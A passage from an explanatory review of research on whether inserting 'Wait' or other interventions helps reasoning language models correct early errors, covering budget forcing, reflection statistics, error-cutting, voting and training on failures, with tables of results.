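Qwen3-4B's failed attempts differ in almost every respect. A model in thinking mode writes "Wait" often, and the hexagon attempt already contained the word before the cut. Jeon and colleagues spaced the cuts equally, so a mistake could be thousands of tokens before the cut or might not have happened yet, and rechecking the last sentence would then find nothing wrong. The model might also have misunderstood the problem from the start, in which case its later steps would be consistent with one another.

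These differences occurred together, so the experiments can't show which matters most. Adding "turtle" to the short answers in Self-Correction Bench would test whether any continuation is enough to prompt a correction. Inserting "Wait" directly after the first false step in an error the model made on its own, with a generous length limit, would test whether "Wait" had failed because it came too long after the mistake or because the model had too little room to fix it.

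Even in ordinary models, "Wait" may help less with natural mistakes. Tsui tested three models on their own mistakes, and they rarely fixed them even when the mistakes were presented as the user's. If "Wait" mainly makes a model treat its own text as critically as a user's, it would probably have little effect on such mistakes.

### What happens after a correct statement?

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether the text before "Wait" is wrong, so adding the word improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. On GSM8K-SC, "Wait" raised the share of mistakes that the models fixed by about 61 points. At that rate, if 5 percent of a model's answers are wrong, the word helps only if it spoils fewer than about 3.2 percent of the right ones. If it fixes only 8 percent of natural mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.4 percent.

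Self-Correction Bench can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model change a right answer to a wrong one, because every answer and step it plants is a mistake. This could happen often in models without reasoning training, since asking GPT-3.5 to review its answers halved its accuracy on common-sense questions in tests by Huang and colleagues. A request for a review is a stronger prompt than "Wait", but both invite the model to look for mistakes.

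The closest test of "Wait" itself is in the last row of the logic results, where von Recum and colleagues added the word after a step meant to be correct. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.04 points at any of the five positions, so reasoning models seem able to check a correct step and continue. But the step was usually in the middle of a chain, so the models did not have to keep a final answer after "Wait". A problem also still passed if three of its eight continuations were wrong.

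Other ways of encouraging correction sometimes cause errors. Adding the vector that Phan and colleagues found made Qwen3-4B better at spotting mistakes in worked solutions, but also slightly more likely to reject correct ones. On problems without planted errors, the vector lowered accuracy in two of 16 comparisons, by at most one point, and raised it or left it unchanged in the rest.

A new user turn also did little damage on average. Jeon and colleagues varied how suspicious an attempt had to look before UPTURN redid it. Redoing every attempt, instead of only the most suspicious 64 percent, lowered mean accuracy by 0.4 points, a net loss of about one correct answer for every 90 additional attempts. But UPTURN discards the end of an attempt before continuing, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to keep an answer it has already given. The loss was larger in one test on attempts that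 another correction method had already revised, where the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 87.0 to 82.0 percent.

A direct test would give the model a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, follow each answer with "Wait", an unrelated word such as "turtle", or nothing, and count how often the model changes the answer. If "Wait" made the model abandon right and wrong answers equally often, the word would be prompting it to switch answers rather than check them.

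## Does making a model think longer by adding "Wait" improve its answers?

Software can also insert "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, even if nobody has found a mistake. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this half of budget forcing, their technique for controlling how many tokens a model uses for reasoning. They intended the extra tokens to make the model double-check its answer, and they report that this often fixes wrong steps.

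### How budget forcing works

The researchers first built their own reasoning model, s1-32B. They had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on 1,000 difficult and varied questions, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results for 26 minutes.

To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts an end-of-reasoning marker at a length limit, sometimes adding "Final Answer:", so the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and appends "Wait", and the model continues from there. The software can repeat this a set number of times before it lets the model produce the marker.

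In one example, s1-32B had to count the letter r in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter, skipped one of the last two r's and got 2. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got 3.

### Two more problems out of thirty

On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised the accuracy of s1-32B from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The model also solved two more of the 500 problems in MATH500 and six more of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The researchers blocked the marker two, four and six times on AIME. Accuracy levelled off at six, and they warn that blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

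A net change of two answers could easily be luck. If "Wait" changed only two answers and were equally likely to fix or spoil each, it would fix both a quarter of the time.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared "Wait" with other words by blocking the marker twice and appending a different text each time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Text after the blocked marker | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
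|---|---|---|---|
| (marker not blocked) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm", and the two words tied on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. When the end-of-thinking marker was blocked without adding a word, the model got 14 fewer MATH500 problems and five fewer GPQA Diamond questions right, so forcing it to continue was not enough by itself. Adding a reflection word at least prevented that loss, but the choice of word mattered little.

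### Most of the curve comes from cutting reasoning short

*s1* became known for a graph of accuracy rising as the model uses more reasoning tokens. It combines runs that the software cut short with runs that it extended. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) examined the two kinds of runs separately on AIME 2024 and concluded that most of the rise comes from cutting runs short.

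Wu compared s1 with three other models while repeatedly halving the limit on their output, starting from a limit that each model rarely exceeded. Accuracy fell in all four models as the limit came down, including two Qwen2.5 models that had no training on long chains of thought. A low limit forces a model to answer problems it hasn't finished, so much of the apparent benefit of longer thinking comes from giving the models enough room to finish.

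The two Qwen models started getting fewer problems right once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length of their original output. But s1 could still solve some problems with only a third of its original output, which suggests that the rest was often repetition.

### Answers that swing back and forth

Extending the reasoning gave much less consistent results. When Wu tested s1 over seven rounds of "Wait", its accuracy stayed fairly steady for the first four and then fluctuated. Some answers changed even during those first four rounds. The model solved one of two problems after one "Wait", but only the other after two.

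A simpler question shows the same thing within a single conversation. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model chose 9.11. After "Wait", it lined up the decimal places and correctly chose 9.8, but after a second "Wait" it argued for 9.11 again. Only someone who already knew the answer would know to stop after the first "Wait".

Wu also ran four other models several times at a temperature of 0.7. All figures in the table are percentages.

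| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

Each gain from the first "Wait" was one more correct answer out of 60 or 90. After the second "Wait," DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7 percent of the time, often after writing that it would re-check its work. Raising the temperature to about 2 reduced repetition but made most of the models much less accurate.

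Wu added "Wait" to a finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, whereas in *s1* Muennighoff and colleagues used it to extend the model's reasoning before it answered. Wu's version is closer to asking the model to review its answer, which also did not help GPT-4 in tests by Huang and colleagues.

### Fixing and breaking

Rounds of "Wait" follow the same arithmetic as reviews of finished answers. If a model has accuracy a, and a round fixes a share c of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones, the new accuracy is

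a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and each round fixes 10 percent of its wrong answers. If each round also breaks 5 percent of the right ones, accuracy falls to 69.5 percent after one round. If it breaks only 2 percent, accuracy rises to 71.6 percent. With more rounds, accuracy approaches the two-state model's limit, c/(b + c), which is about 67 percent in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

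| Rounds of "Wait" | b = 5% | b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 75.3% |
| 6 | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the model's starting accuracy. The same fix and break rates can therefore raise accuracy on a hard set of problems and lower it on an easy one.

Accuracy can also stay flat while many answers change. At 66.7 percent accuracy, with b at 5 percent, each round turns 3.3 percent of all answers from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right. In the early rounds of s1, accuracy likewise held steady while individual answers changed.

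If b and c stay constant and are the same for every question, accuracy can only move in one direction. If accuracy rises and then falls, the rates might change from round to round, or they might differ between questions, with "Wait" quickly fixing some answers and slowly spoiling others.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found this kind of curve. They tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had distilled from its large model R1 by training them on R1's written reasoning. In the first protocol, they blocked the end marker and appended "Wait" a growing number of times, up to the models' maximum length. In the second, they fixed the number of reasoning tokens, between 256 and 16,384, by adding "Wait" until the chain reached that number and then ending it.

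With the first protocol, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. The early rounds therefore corrected at least 29 percent of the wrong answers, but later rounds changed at least 19 percent of the right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose and fell similarly for the other models and problem sets, and the second protocol also gave lower accuracy at large budgets.

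By the end, the model was using about 40 times as many tokens on a school mathematics problem as it used without forcing. The steepest losses therefore come from far more forcing than the few rounds in *s1*.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by a growing variance in the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance v, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve with variance s², whose centre lies at a distance d from the model's. The expected reward is then

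1/√(2π(s² + v)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + v)))

The expected reward is highest when s² + v equals d². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, spreading the answers out makes some of them land near the right one, but spreading them too far puts most of them where there is no reward. With d = 3 and s = 1, the expected reward is 0.004 when v is 0, 0.081 when v is 8 and 0.038 when v is 99. If d is smaller than s, the model is already close, and any extra variance lowers the expected reward.

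To test for this in a real model, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points as entropy increased slightly, from 0.02 to 0.12. When entropy reached 3.0, accuracy was 78.3 percent, below the 83.2 percent the model achieved without any added "Wait".

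These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. A maths answer earns no partial reward for being close, so the two overlapping curves are only an analogy. Entropy would also grow if "Wait" made the model abandon correct answers for assorted wrong ones, and the growing variance would then be an effect of the damage rather than its cause. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an "illusion" because they come from randomness and not from better reasoning. But a model that is right 87 percent of the time still gives more correct answers than one that is right 82 percent of the time. The best number of rounds differs between models and problem sets, so it is hard to know when to stop.

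### One long attempt or several short ones

Ghosal and colleagues also tried using the same token budget for separate attempts at each problem, then taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary attempt, while adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points.

Separate attempts can avoid an early-token error because each starts from the question alone, while an attempt that continues after "Wait" still has its first mistake in the context. In the tank problem, the model may wrongly write "a third of 240" in some attempts but correctly write "a third of 180" in others. Voting fails when the model misreads the problem in the same way most of the time, because more attempts then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

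GSM8K is also a favourable case for voting because attempts are short. At 385 tokens each, about 41 fit into 16,000 tokens. Jeon and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B used about 7,680 tokens per attempt on AIME 2024, so the same budget would cover only two attempts, which produce no majority if they disagree. Ghosal and colleagues report that parallel attempts maintained or improved accuracy on AIME too, but voting can't help much unless the budget is several times the length of one attempt.

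Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite. They found that voting over as many as 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not match s1-32B, and took this as support for their view that a single longer chain works better. However, only s1-32B had received additional training, so the comparison mixes the effect of that training with the effect of how the tokens were used. Ghosal and colleagues used the same model for both methods.

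### Does reflection change the answer?

Reasoning models reconsider their answers on their own, and they usually keep them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer. They then treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection and checked whether the answer had changed.

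More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. This understates the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that get corrected, because most reflections follow an answer that is already correct. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, and its last column divides the net gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

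| Problems | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share of wrong first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On average, reflection raised this model's accuracy from 81.2 to 84.7 percent, closing nearly a fifth of the gap to 100 percent. Almost none of that gain came from AIME 2024. The model reconsidered most often on MATH500, where it was least likely to be wrong, stating about seven answers per attempt compared with four on AIME 2024.

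Some apparent fixes may be mistakes in identifying the model's answers. People who checked a sample judged that about 94 percent of the answers had been correctly identified. If the marker mistook an intermediate result for a first answer, the real answer that followed would look like a correction. On MATH500, where fewer than 8 percent of first answers were wrong, such errors could account for much of the 67 percent.

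The method also misses every correction that a model makes before it states an answer. If a model working on the tank problem wrote "a third of 240" and corrected it to 180 before giving a total, Kang and colleagues would record a correct first try. The first answer usually appears late. In Qwen3-8B's attempts, about 70 percent of the reasoning tokens came before it. Their results therefore show that reconsidering a finished answer seldom helps, but not how often models repair early errors before reaching one.

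Ending Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first answer saved 29.9 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The model had been wrong 15.3 percent of the time, so this means about a quarter more wrong answers. Allowing up to three answers on problems that seemed likely to need them reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5 percent of the tokens.

They also tried to teach models to correct themselves better by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on chains of thought, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. Whatever the share, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at about 5 to 6 percent for Llama and about 4 to 5 percent for Qwen. These are direct measurements of c, about half the 10 percent in the example above. Training on corrections did help in Tsui's experiment, but that test used planted errors rather than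 the models' own mistakes.

### Reasoning without the word "Wait"

If the word "wait" itself improved answers, banning it should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made it almost impossible for models to write "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check", "again" and about a dozen similar words. At each step, the software lowered the scores of all tokens containing these words, so the model had to continue with something else. The table shows accuracy and average length on AIME 2025.

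| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The models reasoned more briefly, and their accuracy stayed about the same. This may be partly because they finished more often. An attempt that reached 32,768 tokens without an answer counted as wrong.

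The models still checked their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a solution that didn't fit and tested its result in both original equations, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times. A model can evidently check a step without using the banned words. This qualifies von Recum and colleagues' conclusion that expressions of doubt help models recover. Their models had to continue from reworded text, while the models under the ban wrote all of the text themselves.

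The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, fared much worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation. They think a model that learned to reason by imitating another model's text depends on the form of that text, including its reflection words, while one trained by reinforcement learning can do without them. The distilled models in this comparison were also smaller, so size could be part of the reason.

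### Tasks where longer reasoning misleads

Longer reasoning can make answers worse even without an inserted "Wait". Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions for which this happens. The simplest kind begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

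They varied how long the models reasoned by asking for a given length in the prompt and setting a token budget. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent with the statements about probabilities and to about 80 percent with the code. OpenAI's o3 was stable with the statements about probabilities and improved with the code. When models went wrong, they had often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

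In a second setup, Gema and colleagues did not control how long the models reasoned. They sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. Length may be a result of difficulty as well as a cause of errors, because a confused model tends to write more. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected the same when they resampled s1-32B's answers until all of them were under a length limit, and found that accuracy was higher with tighter limits. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not fall with length when Gema and colleagues controlled the length through the prompt, which supports this explanation.

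On ordinary arithmetic sets, including GSM8K, their models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer, whereas the small model in the study by Ghosal and colleagues lost 12 points on GSM8K. The two studies used very different models, but they also lengthened the reasoning in different ways. A model prompted to reason longer can use the extra reasoning throughout the problem, while one that receives "Wait" at the end has already reached an answer and has to add something else after it.

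### Putting "Wait" on a schedule

Adding "Wait" earlier in the reasoning might work better than adding it at the end. In *AlphaOne*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) add the word after paragraph breaks in the first part of the reasoning, with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0. This part lasts for 1.4 times the model's usual reasoning length, which they estimate from ten questions. After that, whenever the model writes "wait" on its own, the software replaces the word with the marker that ends the reasoning.

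The researchers compared this with adding about two "Wait"s at the end, as in *s1*. The table shows the average gains over the unmodified model, in percentage points, across six sets of problems in mathematics, coding and science.

| Model | "Wait" at the end | AlphaOne |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.15 | +6.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.48 | +4.65 |
| QwQ-32B | +0.63 | +5.33 |

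*AlphaOne* thus provides independent evidence that "Wait" at the end adds very little. Its gains are harder to interpret because every attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens and the method makes models stop. On AIME 2024, it raised QwQ-32B from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, which allowed four times as many tokens, the same model solved 73.3 percent of those problems without help.

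*CyclicReflex* (2025) alternately raises and lowers the probability of reflection tokens as the model reasons. It reports that this improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 42 to 53 percent on AIME 2024, a gain of about three problems. Kang and colleagues measured 53.3 percent for the same model on the same problems without any intervention, averaged over 32 attempts. Different settings could explain the gap between the two baselines, but because the model can reach 53 percent without the schedule, the result doesn't clearly show that the schedule improved its reasoning.

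### Forced length and learned length

Long reasoning can still improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt to make Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning, its average output on AIME 2025 fell from 14,987 to 2,165 tokens and its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 20.0 percent.

Wu distinguishes the reasoning length a model learns from the length that software imposes. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, its chains of thought grew longer as its answers became more accurate. The training rewarded correct answers, so it reinforced the kinds of extra reasoning that led to them. Software inserts "Wait" after the model has used as much reasoning as it learned to use in training, and the remaining errors are those this reasoning did not catch.

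That training also seems to help mostly by improving the reasoning before the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the models' first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They got a similar result when they trained ordinary models on chains of thought that stated the answer between one and six times. Models trained on examples with six statements were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on examples with one, almost entirely because their first answers were better. The researchers suggest that the additional reflections showed the models more ways to approach a problem.

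Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether "Wait" would help a model trained by reinforcement learning more than it helped s1-32B. The gain of 0.63 points for QwQ-32B suggests that it wouldn't. The gains Phan and colleagues found came after planted errors, so the models had more to fix. Nearly all of these models have open weights and date from 2025 or earlier. Outsiders can't run the same test on most current commercial models because those models don't accept prefilling.

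## What else can prevent or undo an early error?

Inserting "Wait" leaves the wrong text in the model's context. Other remedies avoid the mistake, delete it, outvote it with other attempts, or train the model to recover from it. A few change how the model generates text so that it can revise earlier tokens.

The easiest way to avoid an early error is to let the model reason before it answers. This worked well for GPT-4 in the snowballing experiment, but the first error can then occur in the reasoning instead. Reasoning models already reason before answering, so most newer remedies address mistakes within the chain of thought.

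### Cutting out the mistake

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) call an early wrong assumption or unjustified leap a "thinking trap" if the model's later checks fail to overturn it. They delete the mistake and everything after it, then have the model continue from what is left. In one geometry problem, a model assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a common circle. When they cut the text just before that assumption, the model found the correct, irregular shape.

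To find where to cut, they trained a small model. They first collected 6,000 attempts at 1,500 hard mathematics problems from four reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Another language model read each attempt alongside the correct answer and marked the first segment that committed to a serious error. To estimate the chance that the original model would recover without help, they also sampled 36 continuations from later points in each attempt, preferably points where doubt about the error had started to appear. After filtering, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,661 attempts to predict the location of the error and the chance of recovery without seeing the correct answer.

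If the predicted chance of escape is at least 60 percent, the software leaves the attempt alone. Otherwise it cuts before the trap and the model continues. When the chance is 10 percent or less, the software also raises the temperature or adds a request to rethink the problem from scratch. (That request begins with "Wait", but by then the mistake is no longer in the context.)

The researchers found traps in 89 percent of 484 failed attempts. This high rate is less surprising because the marking model had the correct answer and was looking for the first serious mistake in attempts that had failed. Comparing cutting points is more informative. The table shows the percentage of restarts from each point that reached the correct answer.

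| Model | Cut at the predicted trap | Cut at a later check | Random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Removing the mistake worked better than continuing from a point where the model was already checking its work, but more than four in five restarts still failed. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result when they restarted a small model from its last valid segment.

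Models recovered from early mistakes more often than from late ones. With the mistake still in the context, they recovered about 16 to 20 percent of the time when it came in the first fifth of the attempt and 10 to 11 percent when it came in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leaves more room to reconsider.

On five sets of mathematics and science problems, the full method raised average accuracy by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B by 1.4 points. The method starts from four ordinary attempts at each problem, and it used 31.2 percent more tokens than those attempts alone. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote, although the extra tokens would have been enough for a fifth attempt.

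Cutting too late leaves the mistake in the prefix, while cutting too early discards correct work that the model may do worse the second time. Any cut in a sound attempt also risks losing a right answer. On four of the problem sets, GPT-OSS-20B's ordinary attempts averaged 71.5 percent. Cutting at every detected trap lowered this to 69.1 percent, while deciding when to cut from the predicted chance of escape raised it to 73.9. Always cutting at 25, 50 or 75 percent of the length gave 72.6 to 73.1, so for this model a trained predictor was only about one point better than a fixed rule. Jeon and colleagues' method of adding a new user turn at a chosen cut also depends on predicting the right place.

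Software can also check for mistakes after every sentence, so there is less to delete. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. A simple classifier using the model's activations predicted with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. It detected about 60 percent of the model's actual mistakes as soon as the model had named the quantity.

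After each alarm, the software returned to the end of the previous sentence and sampled again, up to ten times per solution. This was more accurate than beam search, but each retry is only another random draw. If the model picks a suitable quantity 20 percent of the time, it needs five tries on average. The limit on retries can therefore matter as much as the detector. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) examined 225 mistakes that remained after a similar procedure on a bracket-matching task, and in every case the software had already reached its backtracking limit.

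### Sharing notes between attempts

A majority vote can override an early mistake that only some attempts make. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* introduces LeaP, in which attempts share information while they are still running. Every few thousand tokens, each attempt writes a summary of at most 256 tokens and receives a few of the other attempts' summaries. Sending an attempt the summaries least like its own generally worked better than sending the most similar ones.

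LeaP reduced the damage from a bad opening. Starting with the first 15 percent of a failed attempt lowered the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by 7.81 points with LeaP, compared with 19.88 without it. In a harsher test, where all 16 attempts at each problem had bad openings twice as long, LeaP still raised accuracy from 28.75 to 41.88 percent, perhaps because the result of an attempt that recovered could be shared with the others.

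Early exchanges helped most. When the attempts shared summaries only once, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 69.48 percent with an exchange after 4,000 tokens. Accuracy was only 65.33 percent with the latest exchange, compared with 64.47 percent with no exchange.

An attempt with LeaP is about as long as an ordinary one, but the method needs many attempts at once, 32 per problem in the main mathematics tests. With that many attempts, it is also possible to choose the answer by vote. The table compares both options on three sets of mathematics problems, 70 in total.

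| DeepSeek model | Average attempt, ordinary | Average attempt, LeaP | Vote of 32, ordinary | Vote of 32, LeaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7 billion | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

With voting, adding LeaP meant that the smallest model solved one problem fewer, the 7-billion-parameter model solved two more and the largest model solved one more. Voting therefore seems to provide most of LeaP's benefit already. Models that the researchers fine-tuned to write and use summaries gained more. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 65.6 percent with voting, compared with 57.8 percent after similar training without summaries.

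### Testing whether an answer survives

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) gives some votes more weight so that a right answer can win even when most attempts are wrong. The method cuts each finished attempt after 75 percent of its tokens and has the model write the rest again. If the same answer reappears, it gets a full vote. If the second answer is different, each of the two gets a fraction of a vote, which was one eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems.

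Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad science questions, the rates were 66.0 percent for right answers and 22.3 percent for wrong ones. The gap was narrowest for a smaller model on the same questions, at 45.0 and 37.5 percent.

Iwase and colleagues did not test why this happens, but probability could explain part of it. Many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while wrong answers can be spread over many numbers. Suppose continuations from a cut are right 60 percent of the time and give each of four wrong numbers 10 percent of the time. If the original answer was right, it reappears 60 percent of the time. If it was one of the wrong numbers, that same wrong number reappears only 10 percent of the time, even if the model never detects a mistake. Regeneration also removes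 any mistake made after the cut, so the model may avoid it the next time.

A mistake made before the cut stays in the prefix. In the tank problem, "a third of 240" leads naturally to 100 litres, so regeneration would probably produce that wrong answer again. The method therefore offers little protection against an early mistake that many attempts share.

The gain is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers. Let π be the share of attempts that first give the right answer, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. When an answer changes, both candidates get the same fraction of a vote and cancel out. With enough attempts, the right answer therefore wins if π × r_C is greater than (1 − π) × r_W, or

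π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B above, this threshold is about 25 percent, whereas an ordinary vote needs more than 50 percent. Real problems have more than two possible answers, and the rates vary between problems, so the advantage is less predictable.

Rewriting the last quarter of each attempt takes about 25 percent more tokens per attempt, but the method needs fewer attempts. In the median case, it took 4.6 times fewer tokens to come close to the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off. It was less efficient than ordinary voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where ordinary voting already got nearly 97 percent right.

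### Training on mistakes

A model can also learn to recover from errors, but how well it learns depends on whose mistakes it practises on. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then asked it to correct any error in its solution. Its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent, because it changed 15.8 percent of all answers from right to wrong and only 4.6 percent from wrong to right.

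Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with correct ones reduced the damage, but second answers were still only 1.8 points more accurate than first answers. The tuned model had mostly learned to keep its first answers. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore uses reinforcement learning on the model's current mistakes, with extra reward when the second answer improves on the first. Compared with the untrained models, it raised the benefit of a second attempt by 15.6 points on mathematics and 9.1 points on programming. Since reviewing had lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's mathematics score by 11.2 points, it would now raise the score by about 4.4. SCoRe corrects a finished answer after a new instruction, which is easier to arrange than a correction in the middle of an answer.

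Ye and colleagues taught models to make corrections within the answer by pretraining them on solutions in which some wrong steps were followed immediately by the right ones. These models were more accurate than both models trained on the same number of tokens of faultless solutions and the method of returning to the previous sentence. They didn't learn to make mistakes, even when about half the steps in their training data had an inserted error.

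Light fine-tuning, which changes relatively few parameters, did not give the same benefit to models trained only on faultless solutions. Full fine-tuning worked if there was enough data. Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by fine-tuning it on correction traces. Llama's pretraining text probably included people correcting themselves, which could explain the difference. Ye and colleagues also used artificial problems, deliberately removing the difficulties of arithmetic and common sense.

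*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* starts from the observation that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns little from a problem it nearly always solves, because it learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts. The learning signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. The square root is 0.22 when p is 95 percent and 0.5 when p is 50 percent.

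The researchers therefore looked for rare failures. They took 2,147 problems that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts and picked one wrong answer to each. They kept enough of each wrong answer's opening to bring the success rate close to 50 percent, then trained the model to continue from there. In a version that needed less compute, they kept a fixed share of each wrong answer. The table shows the models' accuracy on 131 test problems, with and without the first 30 percent of one of their own earlier answers.

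| Training | No opening | Opening of a wrong answer | Opening of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong openings, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong openings, first half of the answer | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on wrong openings made the model much better at recovering from them. Training on new problems instead gave nearly the same accuracy when the model was given no opening, but it did not improve recovery, so the skill doesn't come just from solving more problems. However, the models trained on wrong openings benefited less from right ones, perhaps because they had become more willing to abandon what they had written.

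Average accuracy on complete problems from five mathematics sets rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Training on new medium-difficulty problems instead raised it to 44.0 percent. But finding the failures took 128 attempts per problem, and the researchers tested only this one small model.

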